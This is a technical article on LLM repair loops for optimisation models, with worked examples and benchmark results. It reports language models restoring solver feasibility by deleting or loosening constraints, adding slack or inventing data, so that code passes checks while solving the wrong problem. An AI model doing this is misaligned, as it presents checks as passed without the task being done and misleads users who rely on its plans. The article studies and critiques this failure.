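# Repair loops driven by solver feedback: when a generated optimisation model passes its checks without being correct

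## How a written problem becomes solver code, and what the repair loop does

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best plan that meets a set of requirements. Manufacturers, hospitals, supermarkets and power companies use it to schedule production, manage patients and stock, and cut energy costs. A person first translates the problem from ordinary language into equations and inequalities, and a program called a solver then computes the best plan. The translation is the harder part. In *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991), Chinneck and Dravnieks wrote that the bottleneck had moved from solving models to formulating large ones correctly. Formulating a model still takes training. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of the commercial users of Gurobi, a widely used solver, held advanced degrees.

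Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, AI systems that generate text and code on request, to turn written problems into code that calls a solver. The first draft often fails, so most systems run the code, send the error message or the solver's result back to the language model, and ask for a revision. This repair loop continues until the solver reports an optimal plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts. Even if the solver reports an optimal plan, the code may not represent the original problem correctly.

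### Variables, objective, constraints and data

*Chain-of-Experts* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example from an earlier dataset. A theme park moves visitors by scooter, which carries two people, or by rickshaw, which carries three. At most 40% of the vehicles may be rickshaws, the park must move at least 300 visitors, and it wants to use as few scooters as possible. The variables are the quantities to choose, which are the number of scooters, x, and the number of rickshaws, y. The objective is the quantity to minimise, here x. The constraints are y ≤ 0.4(x + y), 2x + 3y ≥ 300, and the unstated requirement that neither x nor y is negative. The data are 2, 3, 0.4 and 300. The best plan uses 75 scooters and 50 rickshaws.

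Most of the systems discussed here produce problems of one general form:

```
minimise     c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ
subject to   aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ  (≤, = or ≥)  bᵢ    for i = 1, …, m
             lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ                          for j = 1, …, n
             xⱼ is a whole number                  for j in I
```

The x's are the variables, and the a's, b's, c's, l's and u's are data. The set I lists the variables that must take whole-number values, such as numbers of vehicles. This requirement makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Without it, the problem would be a linear program, which is usually much quicker to solve.

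A formulation consists of the variables, objective and constraints, with their data. It is correct when its objective and the plans it allows match the written problem. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) define what they call semantic correctness in nearly the same way, as code that captures every constraint and objective term in the text. Many formulations can be correct for one text. For example, a modeller could count rickshaws and total vehicles instead of rickshaws and scooters, and describe the same plans with different inequalities.

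### What each verdict establishes

A formulation is feasible if at least one plan satisfies it and infeasible if none does. The solver determines which is the case and returns a status code. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* gives the exact meaning of each code. Four outcomes matter for the repair loop.

| Outcome | What it establishes about the formulation | What it leaves open about the written problem |
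|---|---|---|
| Code error | Nothing about feasibility: the program broke off before producing a usable verdict | Whether the formulation behind the code was right; a misspelt variable name can stop a correct one |
| Infeasible | No plan meets all the constraints at once | Whether the text itself asks for the impossible, or the draft misstates it |
| Unbounded | The objective can improve without limit in some direction | Whether the draft omits a limit that the text states or takes for granted |
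| Optimal | Some plan meets all the constraints, and no allowed plan is better than the one returned, within numerical tolerances | Whether these are the constraints and the objective of the text |

Gurobi warns that an "unbounded" status does not show whether any plan meets the constraints. To find out, the user has to set the objective to zero and solve again. Another status covers models that the solver has proved to be either infeasible or unbounded, without determining which. A run can also stop at a time limit before the solver has proved either optimality or infeasibility.

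"Unbounded" is quite informative as a sign of a modelling mistake, though, since no factory can earn unlimited revenue. AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell (2023) suggested in the first version of *OptiMUS* that such a verdict may point to an accidentally omitted constraint. "Infeasible" is more ambiguous, because the original problem may have no feasible solution. "Optimal" gives no warning of a mistake. Suppose the language model omits the 40% rule in the theme-park problem. The solver then returns "optimal" with no scooters and 100 rickshaws, which is the best plan for a park without a pollution rule. Lian and colleagues call this a silent failure, in which the code runs and the solver returns a feasible plan for the wrong problem.

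### Finding the constraints that conflict

When a formulation has hundreds of constraints, the status "infeasible" alone gives a language model little information about where the error is. Solvers can narrow the search by computing an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be if any one of them is removed.

Suppose the theme park also owns only 100 vehicles. Under the 40% rule, those vehicles carry at most 60 × 2 + 40 × 3 = 240 people, so the park cannot move 300 visitors. Without the fleet limit, it could use 75 scooters and 50 rickshaws; without the 40% rule, it could use 100 rickshaws; and without the visitor requirement, it could use no vehicles at all. The three constraints therefore form an IIS, since they cannot all be met but removing any one makes the problem feasible.

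For a linear program the conflict has a short algebraic proof. Write each constraint with the variables on the left and a "≤" in the middle:

```
–0.4x + 0.6y ≤    0      (rickshaw share)
  –2x –   3y ≤ –300      (visitors)
    x +    y ≤  100      (fleet)
```

Adding the first line, the second line and 2.4 times the third cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ –60. Any plan that met all three constraints would also satisfy this inequality, which is false, so no such plan exists. Chen, Constante-Flores and Li (2023) give the general result in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*. The sets of non-negative multipliers that cancel every variable and leave –1 or less on the right-hand side form a region, and at each of its corner points, the constraints with non-zero multipliers form an IIS. The proof does not apply to problems with whole-number variables,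 for which Gurobi uses methods that test one subset of constraints after another.

The best known of these methods is the deletion filter, which goes back to Dravnieks in 1989 and to the 1991 paper with Chinneck. As Chinneck (2007) describes it in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, the filter starts with the whole infeasible set, removes one constraint at a time, and tests whether the rest is feasible. If it is, the filter puts the constraint back, since the conflict depends on it; otherwise it leaves the constraint out. In the theme park example, the filter discards the two requirements that the numbers be non-negative, because the conflict persists without them, and puts back the other three. One pass is enough because a constraint goes back only when the others are feasible without it, and later deletions cannot make those others infeasible.

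The filter returns exactly one IIS even if the formulation contains several, and which one depends on the order of testing. Two drafts with the same constraints in a different order can therefore produce different conflict messages for the language model. The IIS is not necessarily the smallest conflict, as Gurobi notes about its own tool. For linear programs, each test closely resembles the one before, and Chinneck says the extra time is usually a small fraction of the time taken to discover the infeasibility. The method is slow for mixed-integer programs because each test is a full search.

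An IIS shows which constraints conflict, but not whether any of them is wrong. The solver would return the same IIS if all three theme-park constraints matched the text and the park's request had no solution, or if the language model had misread "1,000 vehicles" as 100.

### The loop in pseudocode

Let P be the written problem and N the limit on revisions. In its simplest form the repair loop is this:

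```
code    = draft(P)                      # language model
verdict = run(code)                     # interpreter and solver
rounds  = 0
while verdict is not "optimal" and rounds < N:
    code    = revise(P, code, verdict)  # language model
    verdict = run(code)                 # interpreter and solver
    rounds  = rounds + 1
return code, verdict
```

The written problem is an input to `draft` and `revise`, but not to `run`. The solver receives only variables, an objective, constraints and numbers, and whether the loop ends depends only on the verdict. Any fidelity to the text in the final code must therefore come from the language model, either in the first draft or in the revisions.

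Systems differ in how much of the problem text they give the model during revision. The regeneration step in *ReLoop* takes the whole problem description along with the diagnosis. In the first OptiMUS, the model received the error message, the code and its own earlier formulation. The 2024 version includes less to keep prompts short. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues show a debugging prompt with the description of the one constraint that failed, the relevant code and the error message. This suits an indexing error, but is less suited to an error in how two parts of the text fit together.

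Systems also differ in what they count as a failure. *SolverLLM* (2025) puts runtime errors into the next prompt and allows up to 12 retries, a limit it takes from an earlier system, LLMOPT. Lian and colleagues also regenerate the code when the solver reports that the formulation is infeasible or unbounded. If it is infeasible, they add the names and bounds of the constraints in the IIS to the message. If it is unbounded, they add the variables that can grow without limit. This difference affects correctness because a language model can often fix a coding error without touching the formulation, but it can make an infeasible formulation feasible only by changing a constraint, a variable or a number.

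### From OptiMUS and Chain-of-Experts to the systems of 2026

Human modellers worked in a similar cycle long before language models. Chinneck describes isolating an IIS, repairing it and starting again if the model is still infeasible. But the person doing the repair generally knew what each constraint was for.

OptiMUS, which AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell built at Stanford University in 2023, used a language model to repair the code. The system wrote a mathematical formulation, turned it into code and ran it. After an error, it revised the code and tried again until the code ran or the rounds were used up. The language model also wrote small tests of the output, for example for negative order quantities, and the system revised the code when a test failed. The researchers tried OptiMUS on 52 textbook problems and measured how often the code ran and produced an output, and separately how often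 the output met all the constraints and was optimal. One or two extra rounds of debugging raised the second figure considerably, and further rounds added almost nothing. According to the researchers, debugging could fix minor errors, among which they counted missing constraints, but not a fundamentally wrong model.

Chain-of-Experts, from Zhejiang University and Huawei, appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024. It divides the work among 11 "experts", which are language models with roles such as interpreting terminology, modelling or programming. A coordinating model chooses which expert works next. When the finished program fails, the experts re-examine their own contributions in reverse order until one finds a mistake. Then the forward pass begins again. In one example, the error message reported an undefined variable in line 41. The programming expert found no mistake in its code,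 but the modelling expert found an error in the model, and the new program ran. Even a plain coding error can therefore lead to a changed formulation, which in this case was apparently an improvement.

Xiao and colleagues also measured the effect of removing this backward pass. Without it, accuracy on a set of elementary problems fell from 58.9% to 55.6%, and the share of programs that failed while running rose from 7.7% to 12.2%. Accuracy on 37 harder problems was low even with the backward pass, at 25.9%, and fell to 22.7% without it. These results are for GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

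The pattern has since become routine. In *SAC-Opt*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe existing approaches as typically solver-driven, with limited fixes based on solver error messages. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, calls returning error messages to the language model the standard feedback loop, and says this loop addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. A loop that also returns infeasible verdicts will address somewhat more. Among the 2026 systems, *OptiAgent* has internal feedback loops for both formulation and code, and Xie's *ORPilot* sends errors and infeasible or unbounded verdicts back for a configurable number of retries. *COOPA* (2026) describes another system with a separate debugging agent. The two early designs are still used for comparison. *OptSkills* (2026) reruns Chain-of-Experts and a later version of OptiMUS with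 their correction mechanisms switched on.

*OptiMind* (2025) trains a model to look at the objective value and printed decisions even after a successful run, and includes a case in which the model then corrected an inequality that pointed the wrong way.

### How studies score correctness

The execution rate is the share of problems for which the code runs and the solver returns a feasible plan. It is easy to measure but cannot reveal silent failures. Measuring correctness requires comparing the generated formulation with the intended one. A line-by-line comparison does not work because two correct formulations may share neither variables nor constraints. Having specialists read every output is slow, and Xiao and colleagues ruled it out as infeasible. They instead scored programs on at least five test cases per problem, but their specialists still needed nearly a month to annotate 37 problems.

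Most studies therefore use objective-value match. They store the optimal value of each problem in advance and count a formulation as correct if the solver returns the same value within a tolerance. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, requires the two values to differ by less than 10⁻⁶. The reference values come from textbook solutions, hand calculation, or solving an expert's formulation. All correct formulations of a problem have the same optimal value, whatever their variables, so the test is easy to run and treats them alike. However, a wrong formulation can also produce the right value by chance.

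Silent failures can be very common by this kind of measure. Lian and colleagues built a benchmark of 190 retail inventory problems in which limits on storage, shelf life, delivery times and supply interact. In the most extreme case, a model's code produced a feasible plan for 173 of the problems (91.1%) but a correct formulation for only one (0.5%). The strongest model produced feasible plans for 72.1% and correct formulations for 22.6% before any verification or repair, so more than two thirds of its plans still solved the wrong problem. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and newer models have appeared since, so these are not typical rates for current use. The researchers could measure correctness only because they had already solved every problem themselves. A company that wants a delivery schedule has no such reference value, so a repair loop working on its problem can use only the solver's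 verdict to decide when to stop.

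## How an edit can restore feasibility and change the problem

A language model can usually make an infeasible draft feasible in several ways. The solver returns "optimal" after each one, whether or not the resulting formulation is correct. A small invented example shows how much the results can differ.

### Five edits to one infeasible draft

A bakery earns 2 on each loaf and 5 on each cake. A loaf takes one hour of oven time, a cake takes two, and the bakery has 100 oven hours. It owes its regular customers at least 30 loaves, and it wants at most half as many cakes as loaves. With x loaves and y cakes, a correct formulation is:

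```
maximise     2x + 5y
subject to   x + 2y ≤ 100      (oven hours)
             x      ≥  30      (loaf minimum)
             y      ≤ 0.5x     (cake rule)
             y      ≥   0
```

Cakes earn 2.5 per oven hour and loaves earn 2, so the best plan has as many cakes as the cake rule allows. That plan is 50 loaves and 25 cakes, for a profit of 225.

Suppose the language model swaps the two variables in the cake rule and writes x ≤ 0.5y. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, where a generated formulation has 5B ≤ 2A but the problem requires 5B ≥ 2A. The swapped cake rule requires at least two cakes per loaf. Thirty loaves then need 60 cakes, and that batch would take 150 oven hours.

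The draft is therefore infeasible, and the oven limit, the loaf minimum and the swapped rule form an IIS. Without the oven limit, the bakery could bake 30 loaves and 60 cakes. Without the loaf minimum, it could bake cakes and no loaves, and without the swapped rule, it could follow the original plan.

Each of the following edits makes the solver return "optimal".

| Edit | Plan | Value | Written rules that the plan breaks |
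|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the rule to y ≤ 0.5x | 50 loaves, 25 cakes | 225 | None |
| Delete the swapped rule | 30 loaves, 35 cakes | 235 | Cake rule |
| Delete the loaf minimum | 0 loaves, 50 cakes | 250 | Loaf minimum, cake rule |
| Raise the oven hours to 150 | 30 loaves, 60 cakes | 360 | Oven hours, cake rule |
| Add a penalised slack to the swapped rule | 30 loaves, 35 cakes | 235 minus the penalty | Cake rule |

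The last edit adds a slack variable s, which cannot be negative and measures how far a plan misses the rule. The rule becomes x ≤ 0.5y + s, and the objective loses a penalty p for every unit of s. Of all the plans that meet the other constraints, 30 loaves and 35 cakes has both the highest profit and the smallest miss, 12.5, so the solver chooses it whatever the penalty. Deleting the rule would give the same plan, but the code still appears to contain one. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method as a standard feature of commercial solvers. It is a legitimate way to handle requests that really conflict, but in the bakery it softens a rule that nobody stated.

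Deleting the oven limit would not pass the checks of a loop that treats "unbounded" as a failure. Without that limit, profit can grow indefinitely, so the solver returns "unbounded" and the loop continues editing the model.

Apart from the penalty, all the wrong edits give a profit above 225, but only deleting the swapped rule guarantees a profit at least that high. The constraints that remain, the oven limit and the loaf minimum, both belong to the correct formulation. The edited draft is therefore a relaxation of the correct formulation, meaning that it allows every plan the correct one allows (including 50 loaves and 25 cakes) and possibly others. Since the objective is the same, the new optimum cannot be lower than 225.

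That argument does not apply to the profits of 250 and 360, because both formulations still contain the swapped rule and so exclude the plan with 50 loaves and 25 cakes. It also does not apply to the slack version, because the penalty changes the objective. Those profits are higher only because cakes earn so much. If a cake earned 2 instead of 5, the correct formulation would give a profit of 200, from 100 loaves and no cakes. Deleting the loaf minimum would then give 120, and raising the oven hours would give 180. With a penalty of more than 0.8 per unit, the slack version would still choose 30 loaves and 35 cakes, for a profit of 130.

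Deleting the swapped rule in that case would give exactly 200, with the same plan as the correct formulation. Leaving out a constraint doesn't change the answer if the best plan satisfies it anyway, and objective-value match then counts the formulation as correct. Wu and colleagues looked for such cases among 359 results with the right value from the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found modelling errors in four (1.1%). One left out a minimum of five large boxes, but the cheapest plan used six. On other data, the same code could return a plan with fewer than five.

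### Why a feasibility check pushes one way

Let C be a set of constraints and F(C) the set of plans that satisfy all of them. If someone removes constraints from C and keeps the smaller set D, every plan that satisfied C also satisfies D:

```
D ⊆ C   implies   F(C) ⊆ F(D)
```

If F(C) contains a plan, so does F(D), so removing constraints can never make a feasible formulation infeasible. The same holds for raising an upper limit, lowering a minimum or replacing "exactly" with "at least". Adding or tightening a constraint can remove the last remaining plan.

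A feasibility check can therefore detect a constraint that the language model invented or wrote too strictly, but not one that it omitted, because leaving out a constraint cannot make a draft infeasible. For the same reason, the check doesn't detect a repair that deletes too much. If the model deletes both the swapped rule and the loaf minimum from the bakery draft, the solver returns "optimal", as it would after a single deletion, with 50 cakes and no loaves. A loop that sends back unbounded drafts as well as infeasible ones can catch some excessive deletions, but only those that let the objective improve without limit.

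This argument covers only which edits pass the check. How often language models make each edit has to be measured. A language model that rereads the bakery's text will probably notice the swapped variables and correct them, but the check does not favour that repair over a deletion.

An infeasible draft allows no plans, so every repair that ends in "optimal", including the correct one, enlarges the set of allowed plans. A larger set is therefore not a warning sign in itself. Comparing the individual constraints before and after the edit gives slightly more information. The correct cake rule allows 50 loaves and 25 cakes, which the swapped rule excluded, but it excludes 10 loaves and 40 cakes, which the swapped rule allowed. Deleting the rule allows more plans without excluding any. However, rejecting every edit that only loosens constraints would also reject some correct repairs.

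### When loosening a constraint is correct

*OptiMind* contains a clear case. Seven warehouses hold 1,793 units between them and require 1,494, and the task is to meet each warehouse's requirement at the lowest transport cost. The model's first draft required the final stock at each warehouse to equal its requirement:

```
initial stock + inflow – outflow = requirement
```

Adding the seven equations cancels all the shipments, because every unit that leaves one warehouse arrives at another. This leaves 1,793 = 1,494, so the draft is infeasible. After the solver reported infeasibility, the language model worked through this sum and concluded that the 299 surplus units had to stay somewhere. It replaced "=" with "≥" and left the stock figures and transport costs unchanged. The problem text required enough stock, not an exact amount, so the looser constraint was correct.

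Wu and colleagues report the same kind of change but reach the opposite judgement. A problem stated a total of 500, and a generated formulation replaced it with "at least 500". Their reviewers classed the result as unfaithful to the text, reasoning that infeasibility does not justify relaxing a stated requirement. In both cases an equality became a lower bound. The solver cannot distinguish the two cases because they differ in what the problem descriptions require.

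Even deleting constraints can be the correct repair. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, a common formulation gives each city a position number and requires the number to rise with every step of the trip. These constraints prevent the route from splitting into separate loops. They must not apply to the last step, back to the starting city, because the numbers cannot keep rising around a loop. OptiMind reports that GPT-OSS-20B, its base language model, often applied the constraints to the starting city as well, which made the draft infeasible. The right repair removes only the constraints applied to the starting city. If the language model removed all the position constraints, the solver would also return "optimal", but the solution might contain two or more separate loops instead of one trip.

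A loosened constraint can do more damage when the objective rewards leaving things out. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, study language-model agents that help parents and school staff in San Francisco choose school start times. Their version of the problem has ten schools and one hard constraint: each school gets exactly one of three start times. The main aims are to spread students across the three times and to change the current schedule as little as possible. If an edit replaced "exactly one" with "at most one", a timetable with no schools would score perfectly on both aims. The researchers list silent modelling errors in freely written code among the weaknesses of general-purpose chatbots for this task.

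Some systems instruct the language model in ways that add to the pressure to restore feasibility. In *Co-Evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026), one repair prompt tells the model to "rewrite the formulation logic to circumvent the identified strict infeasibility". That wording makes feasibility the goal and does not mention the problem text. Another step in the same list skips all repair and reflection as soon as a run ends in "optimal". OptiMind's advice is more careful but also favours feasibility. One of its automatically generated hints for diet problems recommends a lower bound instead of an equality unless the problem demands an exact amount. If the required amount cannot be reached, the hint recommends a penalised slack to avoid infeasibility. This may well help on benchmark problems, where an infeasible draft often contains a modelling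 mistake. It is riskier when the written request has no solution, because the penalty can hide this from the user.

### Planted errors in ORLoopBench

To score repairs, researchers need infeasible formulations whose correct versions they already have. *ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) produces them by using a program to damage working formulations. The program can reverse an inequality, multiply coefficients by ten, add a constraint that contradicts an existing one, or raise a demand until the total exceeds capacity. It can also turn a whole-number variable into a yes/no variable and then require it to be at least 2. In some of the harder cases, the program tightens a bound on a variable, and the list of conflicting constraints shows only the constraint that can no longer hold. Others contain a second conflict that appears only after the agent has resolved the first.

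Every damaged formulation must pass four tests: the original has an optimal solution, the damaged version is infeasible, the IIS includes the damaged constraint, and the reference repair makes the solver return "optimal" again. The last test checks only the solver's status, not whether the repair restores the original objective value. The public collection has 5,362 such cases, including both linear and mixed-integer programs.

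The language model receives a description of the problem, the damaged code and the IIS. At each step it takes one action. It can ask for information, such as a new IIS or the slack in each constraint, or it can change the formulation in one of three ways:

- "Relax" changes the number on the right-hand side of a constraint.
- "Drop" deletes a constraint.
- "Rewrite" replaces a constraint with a new expression.

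The solver runs again after every change. None of these actions changes the objective function. In the bakery example, only "Rewrite" could produce the correct repair, because changing a number on the right-hand side cannot turn x ≤ 0.5y into y ≤ 0.5x.

Ao and colleagues report three main measures. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of the truly conflicting constraints that the model identified. Optimality preservation compares the objective value after the repair with that of the undamaged original. The recovery rate is the share of cases that the model repairs within a given number of steps, usually five. The main text counts a case as repaired if it reaches "optimal" within that limit, but the appendix also requires an objective value within 5% of the original's. It counts a difference of 5% to 20% as a partial success and anything larger as a failure.

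The stricter definition is clearly better than checking feasibility, but in the bakery example it still accepts wrong repairs. Deleting the cake rule gives 235, which is 4.4% above 225, so it would count as a full success. Deleting the loaf minimum gives a result 11% above 225, which would count as a partial success. Only adding oven hours, which gives a result 60% above, would count as a failure.

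Diagnostic accuracy has a different weakness. It usefully measures whether a model recognised the conflict, but not whether it identified the error. The IIS has three members, so under the paper's formula a model that named only the swapped cake rule, and corrected it, would score one third. A model that named all three members and then deleted the loaf minimum would score 100%.

After training on the task with a reward that depends partly on the solver's verdict, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, repaired 95.3% and 97.3% of 450 linear programs within five steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest commercial model tested, repaired 92.4%. Some models repaired most of the programs without identifying much of the conflict. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, repaired 86.2% but named on average 47.8% of the conflicting constraints. Ao and colleagues interpret a high recovery rate with low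 diagnostic accuracy as a sign of lucky repairs. Given how the formula works, however, some of those models may have named the one constraint that mattered.

*OptiRepair* (2026), an earlier system by the same researchers for supply-chain models, also checks whether the repaired model's decisions are sensible according to inventory theory. Such checks can reject a feasible but absurd ordering policy, but they require a field with a well-developed theory of good decisions.

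### Why the reference repairs are correct

Many of the reference repairs in ORLoopBench loosen a constraint. In one example, a factory can make 100 units in total and must make at least 60 of one product and 50 of another. The reference repair lowers the second minimum from 50 to 40. Lowering the first minimum from 60 to 50 or raising the total to 110 would also restore feasibility, and the three constraints give no reason to prefer any of these repairs. The reference repair counts as correct because the researchers had marked the second minimum as the faulty constraint.

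In one transport example, three suppliers can deliver at most 100 units, but four customers require 115. The trained Qwen3-8B cut the largest customer's demand from 35 to 20, and the solver returned "optimal". GPT-4.1 first tried to increase the supply and needed more steps to reach the same repair. Ao and colleagues credit the trained model with recognising that demand is easier to adjust than capacity. But how easy a number is to adjust doesn't show whether it is wrong. If a company's text states a demand of 35, the repaired plan leaves that customer 15 units short.

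The repair is right in the benchmark because the researchers took a formulation with an optimal plan and planted an error in it. A feasible original therefore exists and the IIS contains a constraint that is certainly wrong, so loosening a constraint in the IIS is often a sensible guess. Neither is guaranteed for a user's draft. If the draft is infeasible, it may contain three constraints that each represent the request correctly but conflict because the request is impossible.

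One sample from the training data suggests that even planted errors are not always repaired correctly. The sample is labelled as a reversed inequality. Its code limits x to at most 50, while two other constraints require at least 80. The model answer raises the limit by 30 instead of reversing the inequality. The solver will then return a plan, but with x fixed at exactly 80, whereas an original constraint of "at least 50" would have allowed any value from 80 upwards. The sample may have been simplified for print, so it is only suggestive, but it shows how a relaxation can be accepted in place of a correction when the test is whether the solver returns "optimal".

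Ao and colleagues took some of these problems into account. They include a class of cases with several possible repairs, only one of which preserves the original objective value. In their illustration, loosening one constraint by 10% lowers the objective by 5%, while loosening another by only 5% lowers it by 15%. The reference repair rewrites a third constraint and leaves the objective unchanged. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the objective. In early tests, models also scored 15% higher by choosing constraints with "key" or "target" in their names, so the researchers gave the constraints random names in three of the nine classes.

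In their analysis of 100 failures by the trained Qwen3-8B, the model changed the wrong constraint in 22 cases and loosened the right one too little in 18. Another 42 were chains in which each repair exposed a new conflict. Only 7 restored feasibility but moved the objective by more than 20%. That small number is encouraging for single-constraint editing on planted errors, but it excludes wrong repairs that stayed within 5% of the original objective value, because those count as successes.

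### What happens when the model rewrites everything

In many repair loops, the language model rewrites the whole program instead of editing one constraint at a time. Ao and colleagues tested this on mixed-integer problems such as facility location, vehicle routing and nurse scheduling. They compared how often the solver reported "optimal" for the new program with how often the program also had the intended objective value, and called the gap between the two rates semantic drift. The last column gives the same language models' recovery rates when they edited single constraints.

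| Model | New program reaches "optimal" | New program has the intended objective value | Recovery within five steps with single-constraint edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 22.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 17.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 0.8% | 64.7% |

For the first three models, between 69% and 78% of the programs that reached "optimal" had the wrong objective value. A user who relied on the solver's status would have accepted all of them. Newer versions have since replaced all four models, so the exact rates are out of date, but comparing the columns is still useful.

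Ao and colleagues measured drift by comparing objective values, not the constraints of the new and original programs, which limits what their figures can establish. The appendix does not specify the tolerance for this test. If it was the 5% used elsewhere in the appendix, some of the programs in the third column may also be wrong, as the bakery program with a value of 235 would be. The 28.2% would then overstate correctness.

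The figures also don't show why the programs went wrong. The researchers mention changed objective coefficients, variables with a new meaning and altered links between constraints, but they give no breakdown. A model that rewrites a long program can make many errors unrelated to feasibility, such as mistyping a cost. The results are therefore strong evidence that an "optimal" status is a poor sign of correctness after a complete rewrite, but weaker evidence that models delete constraints to reach that status. Gemini's 3% looks like a different problem, since the same model did well with single-constraint edits. Perhaps its rewritten programs mostly failed to run.

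Small edits do better in the last column, but that result depends on the definition of recovery. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its success rate by editing single constraints if recovery includes the 5% requirement. The main text requires only that the model reach "optimal". Under that definition, the fair comparison is with the 90% figure, and small edits did worse.

Ao and colleagues conclude that constraint-level repair avoids drift because it preserves the original objective and changes only targeted constraints. This does protect the objective, since the model cannot edit it, but changing a single constraint can still change the problem. In the bakery example, deleting the cake rule, deleting the loaf minimum or raising the oven hours changes one constraint and leaves the objective, 2x + 5y, unchanged, yet each edit produces a different problem from the original.

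### Inventing data

An edit can also leave every constraint in place but change the data. While building ReLoop, Lian and colleagues found that language models made up data values during repair, which corrupted the problem. They added a check that blocks repairs that overwrite the data. They do not report how often the models made up values.

Such an edit is hard to notice because the formulation still has the right structure. In the theme-park problem, a fleet of 100 vehicles cannot carry 300 visitors under the 40% rule. If the language model changes the fleet to 125, the solver returns 75 scooters and 50 rickshaws. A reader who compares the code with the text will find the visitor requirement, the 40% rule and the fleet limit, all with the correct variables and inequality signs. The only error is the fleet size, and the solution needs 25 vehicles that the park does not own.

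Generated code often stores the numbers separately from the constraints. ReLoop, for instance, prompts the language model to collect all the numbers from the text in one table, and the constraints look them up by name. This makes the data easier to inspect, but one new line that redefines the table can change every constraint that uses it.

Changing a number is sometimes the right repair. If the text said 1,000 vehicles and the first draft said 100, the repair should change it to 1,000. The planted demand of 35 in ORLoopBench also needs changing, and "Relax" is defined there as changing a number in the formulation. An edit that Ao and colleagues score as a successful repair could therefore, in a user's problem, introduce the kind of invented value that Lian and colleagues try to block. To tell the two apart, someone has to check the number against the original text.

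## What repeated repair does to the share of correct formulations

A draft that passes its checks leaves the repair loop, whether or not it is correct, and the language model tries again on the drafts that still fail. With enough rounds, nearly all drafts will pass, even if most of the repairs are wrong. A simple model shows how far the pass rate can exceed the share of correct formulations.

### A model with two probabilities

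In each round, the language model revises every failing draft. The new version passes and is correct with probability a, passes but is wrong with probability b, and otherwise still fails. Assume for now that a and b are the same for every draft and round. Let p₀ be the share of first drafts that pass and c₀ the share that pass and are correct.

A draft still fails after t rounds only if it failed at first and every repair since then has failed too:

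```
failing after t rounds  =  (1 – p₀) × (1 – a – b)^t
passing after t rounds  =  1 – (1 – p₀) × (1 – a – b)^t
```

If a + b is above 0, the power shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the pass rate tends to 100%. This is true even if a is 0 and no repair is ever correct.

Each round turns a fraction a of the failing drafts into correct passes and a fraction b into wrong ones. The ratio between the two never changes, so the same share of the additional passes is correct however long the loop runs. That share is the marginal correctness of the loop:

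```
marginal correctness    =  a / (a + b)
correct after t rounds  =  c₀ + a/(a + b) × (1 – p₀) × (1 – (1 – a – b)^t)
```

In an example with 100 written problems, 60 first drafts pass the checks, and 45 of those are correct. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, one in five additional passes is correct.

| Round | Pass | Correct | Pass but wrong | Correct among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
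| 1 | 80 | 49 | 31 | 61% |
| 2 | 90 | 51 | 39 | 57% |
| 3 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 55% |
| 5 | 98.75 | 52.75 | 46 | 53% |

The loop raised the number of correct formulations from 45 to 52.75, but it also tripled the number of wrong formulations that pass the checks. As a result, the share of "optimal" plans that come from a correct formulation fell from three in four to little more than one in two.

Iyengar (2026) derives the same expression in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a system that makes independent attempts at a task and submits one that an imperfect check accepts. Iyengar calls the limit, a/(a + b) in the notation used here, the precision ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that further attempts cannot reduce the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, and that this limits accuracy whatever the computing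 budget.

### Harder problems stay in the loop longer

Correctness among passes is a weighted average of c₀/p₀, the rate for drafts that passed at once, and a/(a + b), the rate for those that passed after a repair. This average falls if the second rate is lower than the first. If a and b were swapped in the example, the second rate would be 80%, above the initial 75%. After five rounds, 76 formulations would be correct, and correctness among passes would have risen to 77%.

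A loop that throws away each failed draft and starts again is a useful comparison. If all problems were equally hard, every new draft would have the same chances as the first, so a would be 0.45 and b 0.15. Marginal correctness would then be 75%, the same as for first drafts, and nearly 75 of the 100 formulations would end up correct. A loop that does worse either makes bad repairs or works on harder problems than average.

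The second is very likely, because drafts fail more often on hard problems. Iyengar gives an example from school and competition mathematics, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves a problem 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the measured rates for individual problems imply only 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

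In optimisation too, extra drafts solve fewer problems than the single-draft success rate would suggest. In the SemOPT experiments, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, write solver code for the ComplexLP benchmark. With one draft per problem, the code was correct for 41.4% of the problems. If all the problems were equally hard, eight drafts would include a correct one for nearly 99% of them. In the experiments, even 64 drafts included a correct one for only 64.9%.

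So a and b differ between drafts, and marginal correctness can change from round to round. Suppose 20 of the 40 failing drafts in the example contain only coding slips, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and the other 20 contain conflicting constraints, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.25.

| Round | Additional passes | Correct | Marginal correctness in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
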